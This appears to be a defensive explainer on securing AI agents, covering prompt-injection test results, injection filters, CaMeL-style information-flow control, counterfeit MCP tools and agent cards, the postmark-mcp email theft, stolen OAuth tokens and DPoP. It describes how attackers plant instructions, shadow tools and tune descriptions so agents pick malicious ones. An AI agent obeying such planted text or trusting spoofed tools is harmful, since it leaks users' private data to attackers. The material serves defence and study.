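Developers can show a model many injection attacks during training and reward it for completing the user's task anyway. OpenAI has automated this with GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, while the models it attacks earn one for resisting and finishing their task. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on scenarios it had not trained on, far more often than human testers did, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). In a live test, it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

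After training against such attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss in the model's general abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

But the 0.05% was measured against the attacker that OpenAI used to train the model. The security firm Gray Swan runs a separate test of indirect injections, which are hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic's system card (safety test report) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026 results for its own models and its competitors'. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, as *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report.

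| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, despite its near-perfect score against GPT-Red. A model can learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming much more resistant to other attackers' methods.

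Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate within 15 would be about 38% (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In a Gray Swan test in November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests may have used different attacks, so these figures don't show exactly how much resistance has improved since then. The published comparison for Opus 5 stops at 15 attempts, but a stranger can send Maria far more emails than that.

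Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and real attackers choose the scenarios that suit them.

The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic's next models improved further, but that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Radware relied on such claims in ShadowLeak.

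Training has made these attacks much less likely to succeed against the best models, with little loss of usefulness, but it doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI calls firm guarantees against prompt injection "challenging", and Schneier considers complete prevention impossible in the general case. Even with a low failure rate, many attacks can succeed if the attacker sends the same email to a million people.

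### Filters that look for attacks

A filter checks text before it reaches the model. It may look for known patterns or use another language model to judge whether a document is safe. Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models on harmless README files, files with planted instructions, and files that linked to such instructions. The table gives the share of files that some of these filters marked as unsafe.

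| Filter | Harmless file | Planted instruction | Planted instruction behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The Anonymize scanner caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless file, so an agent that relied on it could hardly work. The scanner built specifically to detect prompt injection did no better than chance, since it flagged the same share of harmless and harmful files. Eight other scanners detected no attacks.

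GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the instructions in the file itself and raised no false alarms, which is much better than the paper's overall conclusion about filters suggests. They missed most of the instructions behind a link, perhaps because they judged only the first file. The researchers gave these models a very short prompt, so a more careful one might improve the results. All the reported percentages are multiples of 10, which suggests small samples.

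Willison considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can reword the text until it gets through the filter. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train a filter on. His company sells a competing form of protection, but EchoLeak did get past Microsoft's classifier.

Simpler filters can remove hidden text or exclude outside material. Radware recommends stripping invisible text from emails, which should cause the user little inconvenience but won't remove instructions in visible text. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some contexts. This blocks the route EchoLeak used, but an agent with this setting could not read Maria's referral letter.

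### Controlling where data can go

Training and filtering both depend on recognising an attack. Information-flow control instead limits what the agent can do with data, even if the model has followed a planted instruction. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that each piece of data carries a label, which stays with it when the agent combines it with other data, and a policy determines where data with that label may go. The approach is closely related to Hardy's confused deputy problem. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines when a program is free from confused deputy attacks and relates this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns the influence of untrusted input on trusted actions.

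CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies the idea to agents. It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. For Maria's errand, it would run roughly like this:

1. One model sees only Maria's request, never the contents of her mail. It writes a short program: find the referral letter, take the clinic's address from it, fetch the latest ECG and send it to that address.
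2. Another model reads the letter and returns the address. It cannot call any tools, so an instruction in the letter to forward her other mail has no effect.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. It can then allow the action, refuse it or ask Maria.

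Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value within it, such as by giving a false address for the clinic. The labels are meant to catch this by showing that the address came from an email and that the ECG is private.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve email, calendars and similar tools. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. This seven-point loss is larger than the one OpenAI reports for training, but CaMeL's protection depends on correct code and a suitable policy rather than on how cleverly an attacker words the text.

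Writing that policy is difficult because the real address of Maria's clinic also comes from an email. A rule against sending health data to an address from an email would block her errand as well as the theft. The interpreter would have to ask for her approval, and if it asks too often, she may start approving without reading. A developer could reduce the questions by checking addresses against a trusted register of clinics, but someone would have to maintain the register.

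CaMeL also doesn't ensure that what the agent tells Maria is true. If a planted sentence makes the model that reads her mail report the wrong appointment time, the policy may not block it, because no data has gone to a forbidden recipient.

Lahjouji and Colaco advise developers who can adopt only one advanced protection to choose information-flow control. It is the only mechanism in their survey that also covers leaks arising when an agent combines data or draws conclusions over several sessions. They found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, so CaMeL's score on AgentDojo doesn't show how well it would work with a mailbox, a health record and a payment account together.

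Maria can't add this protection herself because a developer has to build it into the agent. Willison notes that such designs don't help users who choose which tools to connect. He advises those users never to combine private data, outside text and a way to send data out. Maria could follow that advice by using an agent that can read her mail but can't send anything, and then sending the ECG to the clinic herself.

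## Fake services, tools and agents

An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still send Maria's ECG to a criminal if it mistakes the criminal's booking agent for the clinic's. To avoid this, it has to check who the other party is, but often it has little information beyond a name and a description, both of which the other party wrote.

### How an agent finds the other party

The simplest way for the agent to find the clinic is by its web address, which it can take from the referral letter or look up in a search engine. An attacker can register a domain that differs from the clinic's by one letter and copy the clinic's pages. Language models also sometimes invent addresses and names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how an attacker can work out which names, such as those of software repositories, several models tend to invent, and register them first.

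The agent may instead reach the clinic through a tool. Every MCP server that Maria has connected sends her agent a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts. The language model reads the entries and picks the tool that seems to suit the task. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) points out that MCP requires each name to be unique on its own server but not across servers. Two servers run by different people can therefore both offer a tool called "book_appointment", and nothing in the name, description or schema proves who runs either server.

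A2A uses agent cards, files in which organisations state their agent's name, abilities and address, and how other agents should log in. The A2A Project recommends that organisations with public agents publish the card at a standard location on their own domain, where anyone who knows the domain can find it. Agents can also get cards from a registry, or a developer can enter the details by hand. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), the requesting agent's model then reads the card and decides, without human review, whether to use the agent it describes.

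An attacker can copy the card for the clinic's agent, replace the address with his own and publish the result on another domain. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for agent developers, explains that an attacker who can substitute his version for the real card can also remove the login requirement or list abilities that the clinic's agent lacks.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, notes that an agent can search for tools and other agents before or during a task. A developer who chooses a booking service in advance has time to check it, but probably nobody will check one that a user's agent finds partway through a task.

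### Cisco's taxonomy

In December 2025, the network equipment company Cisco published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). It defines "trusted agent spoofing" as posing as a legitimate agent or MCP service to pass on malicious instructions or results that others will trust. This definition covers both spoofing and impersonation. In the report's example, an attacker registers a tool under the same name as a genuine database tool but with a higher priority. Agents that call the tool by name then reach the attacker's tool instead, and the attacker can read and change their queries.

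Chang and colleagues separately define "identity obfuscation" as manipulating how an agent's or user's identity appears to evade detection, tracking or access controls. The term mainly concerns services that have to check which agent is contacting them.

The taxonomy also lists several narrower attacks by name. Security researchers generally use the terms as follows:

- **Name squatting** means registering a name that people or agents expect to belong to someone else.
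- **Tool shadowing** means giving a malicious tool a name or description that leads the model to prefer it to the real one. *MCP-38* (2026) gives examples such as look-alike characters in the name and descriptions packed with common search terms.
- **Tool poisoning** means hiding malicious instructions or behaviour in a tool, and often works by prompt injection.
- **Capability inflation** means claiming abilities that a tool or agent doesn't have.
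- **A rug pull** means replacing a tool with a malicious version after people have come to trust it.

An attacker can write a persuasive tool description without access to Maria's agent. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes an attacker who builds a similar agent, rewrites the description until that agent reliably picks his tool, and then publishes the tool in an open registry. A filter that looks for planted instructions may miss the description, because it can look ordinary and contain no instructions to the model.

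### The copied Postmark connector

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as invoices and password resets. Its MCP server, available on the code-sharing site GitHub, let agents send email and use templates. In September 2025, an unaffiliated developer published a copy, also named postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry from which programmers install software.

The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code, which added a hidden recipient to every email so that the developer's server received a copy. The agents did not detect this because the tool still sent their emails and reported success, without showing the model the extra recipient. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, confirms that this version sent out copies of emails.

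Postmark also says that 15 harmless versions preceded the malicious one. The company says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. The name was therefore available, and a programmer who searched npm for Postmark's server could have found only the copy.

Koi reports that the developer used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects, and it speculates about why an honest programmer might have turned malicious. Postmark instead describes him as a malicious actor who built trust in order to abuse it. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

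Nobody has published a reliable count of the stolen emails. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Downloads are a poor measure of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

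The dates also suggest a shorter episode than Koi describes. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and puts total downloads at about 1,640. The malicious version appeared on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two days is hardly long enough for the tool to have become part of developers' daily routine, as Koi claims it had. OSV listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. Koi sells protection against such packages, so it had an interest in making the theft look large, though the theft is not in doubt.

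In Cisco's terms, the developer combined name squatting with a rug pull. Anyone who checked the tool when it first appeared would have found the false name but not the code that stole emails, which did not exist yet.

### How often agents choose a counterfeit tool

The users of postmark-mcp had installed the fake themselves. Anbiaee and colleagues tested what happens when an agent must choose between a genuine tool and a counterfeit. They connected one genuine and one malicious MCP server to an agent and asked it to fetch and store a dummy dataset, which was the genuine tool's job.

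The fake tool varied in three respects, giving twelve combinations. Its name was either unrelated to the task or identical to the real one. Its description was unrelated, copied, or reworded to add claims such as "officially verified". Its schema either accepted the same inputs as the real tool or required different ones. For each combination, each of five models received ten differently worded requests five times, making 50 trials per model. The table shows how often the agent chose the fake in six of the combinations.

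| Fake tool's name, description and inputs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, different inputs | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, copied description, different inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, unrelated description, same inputs | 12% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| Same name, copied description, same inputs | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
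| Same name, claims of approval, same inputs | 96% | 26% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval, same inputs | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

Copying only a tool's name almost never worked. When the fake copied both the name and description, its average success rate rose from 0% to 78% if it also accepted the same inputs as the real tool. An attacker can easily match those inputs, because anyone who connects to the tool's server can see its schema.

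Three models chose the complete copy in all 50 trials, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The two tools looked almost the same, so this result doesn't show that the models preferred the fake for its content. A random choice would have picked each tool about half the time, so something else, perhaps the order of the tools in the list, probably determined which one they chose. In another setup, the same factor might lead these models to choose the genuine tool just as consistently.

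In 94% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the complete copy by asking the user which tool to use. This is safer than guessing, but Maria could answer correctly only if the question also showed who ran each tool, because the tools' names and descriptions would be identical.

The last row of the table shows that banning duplicate names would not solve the problem. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that condition with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4 chose the fake in 25% of trials on average, though the rate varied greatly with the name. Adding fakes did not always help the attacker. When the fakes had the genuine tool's name or a close variant, the same inputs and an unrelated description, raising their number from one to ten increased Qwen's error rate from 40% to 100% but reduced DeepSeek's from 28% to zero.

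The experiment covered a single task, and the malicious server was already connected when each trial began. It therefore measures how badly agents choose once a fake is among their tools, but not how often a fake gets connected.

### Agent cards on the open internet

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones, so few organisations seem to publish them openly so far. Two reviewers read every card and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies and included an instruction to make it the top recommendation for such tools. The reviewers did not test what the agents did, so a criminal's card describing a believable clinic would have counted as harmless.

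The team also tested using language models to screen cards before the agent uses them. GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Because most cards were harmless, more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards, which would make it nearly useless for automatic screening.

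Such screening can find boastful claims, planted instructions and some deceptive addresses. But if an attacker copies an honest clinic's card and changes only the address to an ordinary-looking one, the screener has almost nothing to detect.

### What a signature on the clinic's card proves

A digital signature can reveal changes to a card. The clinic creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It signs the card with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

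*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing the A2A specification as accessed on 2 November 2026, reports that it makes signing cards optional and recommends, but does not require, that agents check any signature they find. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* describes version 1.0 in the same way. In AG2's software, developers have to switch on signing and checking separately.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes how the check works. For the clinic's card, it would run like this:

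1. Maria's agent puts the card's contents into a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that differences in layout don't matter.
2. It reads which key the signer used and where to find the public key. This information comes with the signature.
3. It fetches the public key and checks the signature against the contents. If anyone has changed even one character of the address since the clinic signed the card, the check fails.

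A successful check proves that someone who controlled the private key signed exactly these contents, but not that the key belongs to the clinic. An attacker can copy the card, insert his own address, sign it with his own key and tell the agent to fetch the matching public key from his server. The check will still succeed. Maria's agent can detect this only if it already has the clinic's real key or domain on record, or can get it from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

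| What happens to the card | Result of the signature check | What would stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the address in the signed card | Fails | The check itself |
| Someone changes the address and deletes the signature | No signature to check | Refusing unsigned cards |
| An attacker signs a copy with his own key | Passes if the agent accepts any key | A list of accepted keys |
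| A look-alike clinic signs its own card | Passes | Comparing its domain with a trusted register |
| A thief signs a false card with the clinic's stolen key | Passes | Withdrawing the key once someone notices |
| The clinic exaggerates what its agent can do | Passes | Testing the agent or reviewing its claims |

If agents also accept unsigned cards, the easiest way around the check is to delete the signature. A developer could make the agent refuse unsigned cards, but it then couldn't deal with any clinic that hasn't adopted signing.

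In their survey of standards in *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly find that A2A's signatures protect a card's integrity, but that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims. A signature also does not prevent a genuine clinic from asking for more data than the appointment needs.

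### Domain certificates

When Maria's agent opens a secure web address, the server presents a certificate, which a certificate authority issued after checking that the applicant controlled the domain. The agent's software verifies the certificate and encrypts the connection, so someone on the same wireless network can't replace the clinic's card in transit.

A certificate shows that the agent has reached the domain it asked for. It doesn't help if the agent asked for the wrong domain, because the owner of a look-alike domain can get a valid certificate as easily as the clinic can. It also doesn't help if an intruder has broken into the clinic's website and replaced the card there.

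### Reviewed registries

A registry can connect a name to a real organisation if its operator checks who is behind each entry. For example, a trusted registry of clinics could list each clinic's domain and signing key, giving Maria's agent an independent record to compare with the card. Many existing registries accept submissions from anyone, so an entry in one proves little.

*Cartograph* (2026) proposes a registry whose operator writes and signs the tool descriptions. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. This should make tool shadowing harder, because an attacker could no longer choose the exact words the model reads. But the operator can describe only what it knows, and describing postmark-mcp as a tool for sending email would have been accurate even after the theft began. A registry that many agents trust would also be an attractive target.

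Anbiaee and colleagues recommend linking every tool to a verified provider and having the agent's software enforce that link. Ordinary program code would then offer the model only the booking tool from the provider Maria approved, regardless of what another server named its tool.

### Pinned versions and changed behaviour

A developer can pin a tool, which means fixing the exact version the agent uses, so that an update takes effect only after someone approves it. Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have protected users from the email theft introduced in version 1.0.16, but anyone who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would have continued to have their emails stolen. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone still has to review new versions promptly.

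A tool can change its behaviour even when its version is pinned. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses although their version numbers had not changed, three of them after being reinstalled. Such a change is not necessarily an attack. For example, some tools pass requests to a remote service, which its owner can alter without touching the program on the user's computer.

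Chen and colleagues propose comparing a tool's behaviour with an earlier record. When a developer first approves a tool, the system sends it a set of test inputs and stores the responses. Later it repeats a secret selection of these tests and refuses the tool if the new responses differ too much from the stored ones. In a trial of 16 tasks using tools that had turned malicious, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by false data from 15 to 9. The agent completed as many tasks with the check as without it, so counting completed tasks would not have revealed the false data.

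The remaining nine cases show that the tests must exercise the part of the tool that changed. The tests also cannot detect theft that leaves the tool's responses unaltered. Postmark-mcp would have passed because it sent every email as requested and reported success. Koi caught it by noticing a suspicious change in the new version, and an employer could also have caught it by checking outgoing emails for unexpected recipients.

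Maria's agent cannot learn from any of these checks which clinic she meant. Before it first sends the ECG, the agent could show her the clinic's name, street address and domain from a trusted register, then remember the clinic's key for later visits. If a forged referral letter named a different but real clinic, all of these details would be correct and she would probably approve them. Her doctor's practice could tell her the right clinic, as long as she called a number she already had and not the one in the letter.

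## Shared passwords and stolen tokens

Once Maria's agent has found the right clinic, it still has to get her ECG from the health-record service. It needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the service accepts as a sign of permission. Maria could give the agent her password, a developer could store a long-lived key for it, or Maria could approve an OAuth grant so that the agent receives a token. All three methods let the agent fetch the file, but they differ in how much a thief can do with a stolen credential and how easily Maria can stop him.

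### Password, key or token

*Back to the Future*, a 27 August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that companies are deploying agents using practices that security staff have tried to stop for decades. People share their passwords with agents, developers give them keys that never expire, and both allow more access than the task needs. The post draws on public comments and talks with industry but gives no figures. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate parties with their own identities.

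If Maria gives the agent her password, the record service can't restrict the agent to reading, because it can't tell the agent from Maria. NIST considers this a particular problem for payments and health data, where a service may later have to prove who made a transaction. A thief who gets the password can do everything Maria can, which may include changing it and locking her out. A second factor could stop the thief from logging in, but an agent that works while Maria is asleep also needs a way past that check.

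A long-lived key, or API key, is a fixed string that a service issues to a program. A developer pastes it into the agent's settings once, and it works until somebody deletes it. The service can see whose key it is but not who is using it. Some services let developers restrict a key, so NIST overstates the problem when it says that API keys give broad access and allow no finer limits. But even a restricted key works for anyone who copies it. Copying is often easy because developers leave keys in plain text in configuration files, notes and logs.

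An OAuth token lets the service identify which application Maria approved and for which data. A thief who copies the token gets only that access, and only until the token expires.

| Credential | What the service sees | What a thief gains | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Maria | Everything Maria can do | Maria changes the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it |
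| Long-lived key | The account that owns the key | Everything the key permits, until someone notices | A developer deletes the key and replaces it in every program that uses it |
| OAuth bearer token | The approved application, acting for Maria | The approved scope, until the token expires | Maria cancels the grant for that application |

A token limits access only as much as the grant behind it does. NIST points out that moving to modern standards doesn't by itself fix overly broad access. If Maria's assistant requests access to her whole record and can renew that access indefinitely, a thief who steals its tokens gains about as much as he would from a key.

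What an agent can access also depends on where it runs. Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. Such an agent can open every file its user can, including files where other programs store their keys. NIST suggests a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and commands the agent can use.

An employer can impose such rules on its staff, but a bank or clinic has little control over the agents its customers bring. NIST therefore expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy to use.

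### The Salesloft Drift theft

Companies use Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, for marketing. Many used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their customers. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports Salesloft's finding that intruders had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens.

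*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the thieves then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. They used ordinary database queries, first to count the records and then to retrieve them. One query asked for users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another for up to 10,000 customer-support cases.

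Google believes the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as Amazon's. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number with confirmed losses may be lower.

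The thieves' requests carried valid bearer tokens, so Salesforce answered them as it would have answered Drift. The thieves did not need to deceive the chat agent or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The theft therefore reveals little about language models, but it shows the danger of one company holding tokens for many people's accounts at other services, as the company behind Maria's assistant does.

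On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, which was much simpler than asking hundreds of companies to change their passwords. The grants had also limited the damage in Google Workspace, where the thieves could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift. But revocation couldn't bring back the exported data, so customers still had to search it for passwords and keys and replace any they found. On 28 August, Google extended its warning from the Salesforce connection to every token that customers had stored in Drift or connected to it.

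### Shorter lifetimes and one service per token

If Maria's access token lasts 45 minutes, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log can't use it. But a thief who steals the refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens, may be able to get them too. The Hacker News reported that the Drift thieves stole refresh tokens as well, so shorter-lived access tokens would not necessarily have stopped them.

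A service can make refresh tokens safer by replacing each one when the agent uses it. If a thief and the agent both present the same refresh token, the service detects the reuse and can cancel the grant. OAuth also requires applications that have their own secret to present it when they renew a token. This stops a thief who has only the token, but not one who has also broken into the company that runs the application and taken its secret.

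Another repair makes a token valid at only one service. An agent has to show its token to the service it is using, and that service might be dishonest. If a calendar tool and the record service accepted the same token, the calendar tool could copy it and request Maria's ECG. Developers can prevent this as follows:

1. When the agent requests a token, it names the service where it intends to use it.
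2. The authorisation server, which is the system that issues tokens, records that service in the token as its audience.
3. Every service rejects tokens that name a different audience.

This would not have stopped the exports from Salesforce, because the thieves used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

### PKCE

A thief can also strike before the agent has a token. Another program on Maria's phone or laptop might intercept the one-time code on its way through her browser and try to exchange it for a token first. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) ties the code to the application that began the login:

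1. The assistant generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret.
2. It computes a challenge from the verifier with SHA-256, a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly work back from that value to a long random text.
3. It sends the challenge to the record service at the start of the login. The service stores the challenge with the one-time code.
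4. When the assistant hands in the code, it also sends the verifier. The service computes SHA-256(verifier) and issues a token only if the result equals the stored challenge.

Under PKCE, a thief who intercepts the authorization code, and even the challenge, can't produce the verifier needed to exchange the code for a token. PKCE gives no protection after that exchange, so a thief who later steals a bearer token can still use it.

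### One DPoP request, step by step

Proof of possession protects the token itself, because the service accepts it only from a party that also holds a secret key bound to it. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines a way to add this check to OAuth, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). DPoP became an internet standard in September 2023.

Before Maria's agent requests a token, its software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it exchanges the one-time code for a token, it attaches a DPoP proof, a short statement that contains the public key and is signed with the private key. The authorisation server checks the proof and links the token to the public key, for example by writing a hash of the key into the token.

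To fetch the ECG, the agent sends the token together with a new proof, which it makes for this request alone. The proof contains the following:

| Entry | In Maria's request | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The agent's public key | Use of the token with someone else's key |
| Method | "GET", the web's command for fetching something | Reuse of the proof to change or delete data |
| Address | The ECG's address at the record service | Reuse at another address or service |
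| Time | The moment the agent made the proof | Reuse much later |
| Identifier | A random string | A second use of the same proof |
| Token hash | SHA-256 of the access token | Use of the proof with a different token |
| Server value (optional) | A recent, unpredictable string from the record service | Proofs that someone prepared in advance |

The agent signs all these entries together, and the record service then makes its checks. The most important are that:

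1. the signature matches the public key in the proof;
2. the method and address match the request that has actually arrived;
3. the proof is recent, and contains the server's value if the service supplied one;
4. the token hash matches the token;
5. the public key is the one linked to the token.

Suppose a thief has copied the token from a log. If he sends it without a proof, a service that supports DPoP must refuse it. If he signs a well-formed proof with his own key, it passes the first four checks but fails the last, because the token is bound to the agent's key. If he puts the agent's public key in the proof instead, the first check fails because his signature doesn't match that key. If he has also copied one of the agent's proofs, he can at most repeat the same kind of request at the same address for a few seconds or minutes. The service can prevent this too by keeping a list of the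 proof identifiers it has already seen.

The proof does not sign the body of the message, where a payment request would often carry the amount and recipient, or the part of the address after a question mark, where some services specify which file is requested. Fett and colleagues left these parts out to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to prevent others from altering them.

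DPoP's protection also depends on where the agent's software stores the private key. If Salesloft had used DPoP but kept the keys beside Drift's tokens, the thieves could have taken both. A hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, would have prevented the theft of the keys. But an intruder who could run code inside Drift's systems could still have used the module to sign requests for as long as the access lasted.

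The service also has to support DPoP. An older one that doesn't will probably accept the token without a proof, like any other bearer token. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, lists it as one of two acceptable methods. NIST says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft, for both people and agents.

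### What MCP requires, and since when

MCP's authorisation rules have become stricter in stages. The client is the software on the agent's side of the connection, and the server is the program that offers the tools.

- 26 March 2025: Model Context Protocol (2025) requires every client to use PKCE.
- 18 June 2025: Model Context Protocol (2025) adds that a client must name the server for which it wants a token.
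- 25 November 2025: by this revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) also requires servers to reject tokens issued for anyone else, and clients to abandon a login if the authorisation server doesn't declare support for PKCE.
- 28 July 2026: Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a one-time code, if the reply names it, and never to reuse their own credentials at a different authorisation server.

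The July revision went live that day, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says support is still rolling out across the company's products.

The check on the sender addresses a risk that grows with the number of services an agent uses. A criminal might run one of them and try to make the client send over a code that an honest authorisation server had issued. The client can now compare the server name in the reply with the one it recorded at the start. If an authorisation server neither includes its name nor declares that it will, the client may still proceed. A later version is expected to end this exception (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

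The revision also discourages letting any client register itself with an authorisation server. The preferred replacement is for the developer to publish the client's details at a web address. This is less reliable for clients that receive the code on the user's own computer, because another program there can pretend to be the client. In those cases, the authorisation server should show an extra warning.

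These requirements apply only if a developer adopts the authorisation rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes the rules optional and applies them only to connections over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A tool that runs locally on Maria's computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings, which can mean using a stored key of the kind NIST warns about.

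The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing on a token it has received. If Maria's agent uses an MCP server to reach her health records, that server needs a separate token for the record service. The document recommends, but doesn't require, short-lived access tokens. It requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that have no secret of their own.

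Under MCP's rules on scope, an agent's access can grow over time. A client should request only the permissions it needs, but if the server gives no guidance, it requests every permission on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. When a later task needs more, the client requests the new permissions along with its earlier ones. Maria's agent might start with permission to read her appointments and, after a few months, be able to read and change much of her record, even though each request looked reasonable when she approved it.

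Neither of the two July 2026 documents on authorisation mentions DPoP, and they require clients to send tokens in the bearer-token format. Yet WorkOS writes that MCP recommends tokens that work only for their rightful holder. It may be relying on MCP's instruction to follow the security advice in OAuth 2.1, which WorkOS says recommends such tokens. A developer can still meet all of MCP's own requirements while giving an agent a token that works for anyone who steals it.

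Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* adds that the July changes improve how a client authenticates to a server but leave developers to handle agent identity, delegation, audit and the authorisation of individual requests. Tigera sells security software, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

### When the agent signs the harmful request

DPoP doesn't stop planted text from turning the agent into a confused deputy. If a planted email gets Maria's agent to fetch her psychiatric notes and email them to a stranger, the agent's software signs a new proof for each request with the correct key, so every check succeeds.

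DPoP helps against planted text that tells the agent to reveal its token, because whoever receives the token can't use it without the key. A developer can also keep the token and key in the program around the model, so that the model can't reveal either. GoCardless does this with the token that authenticates a business.

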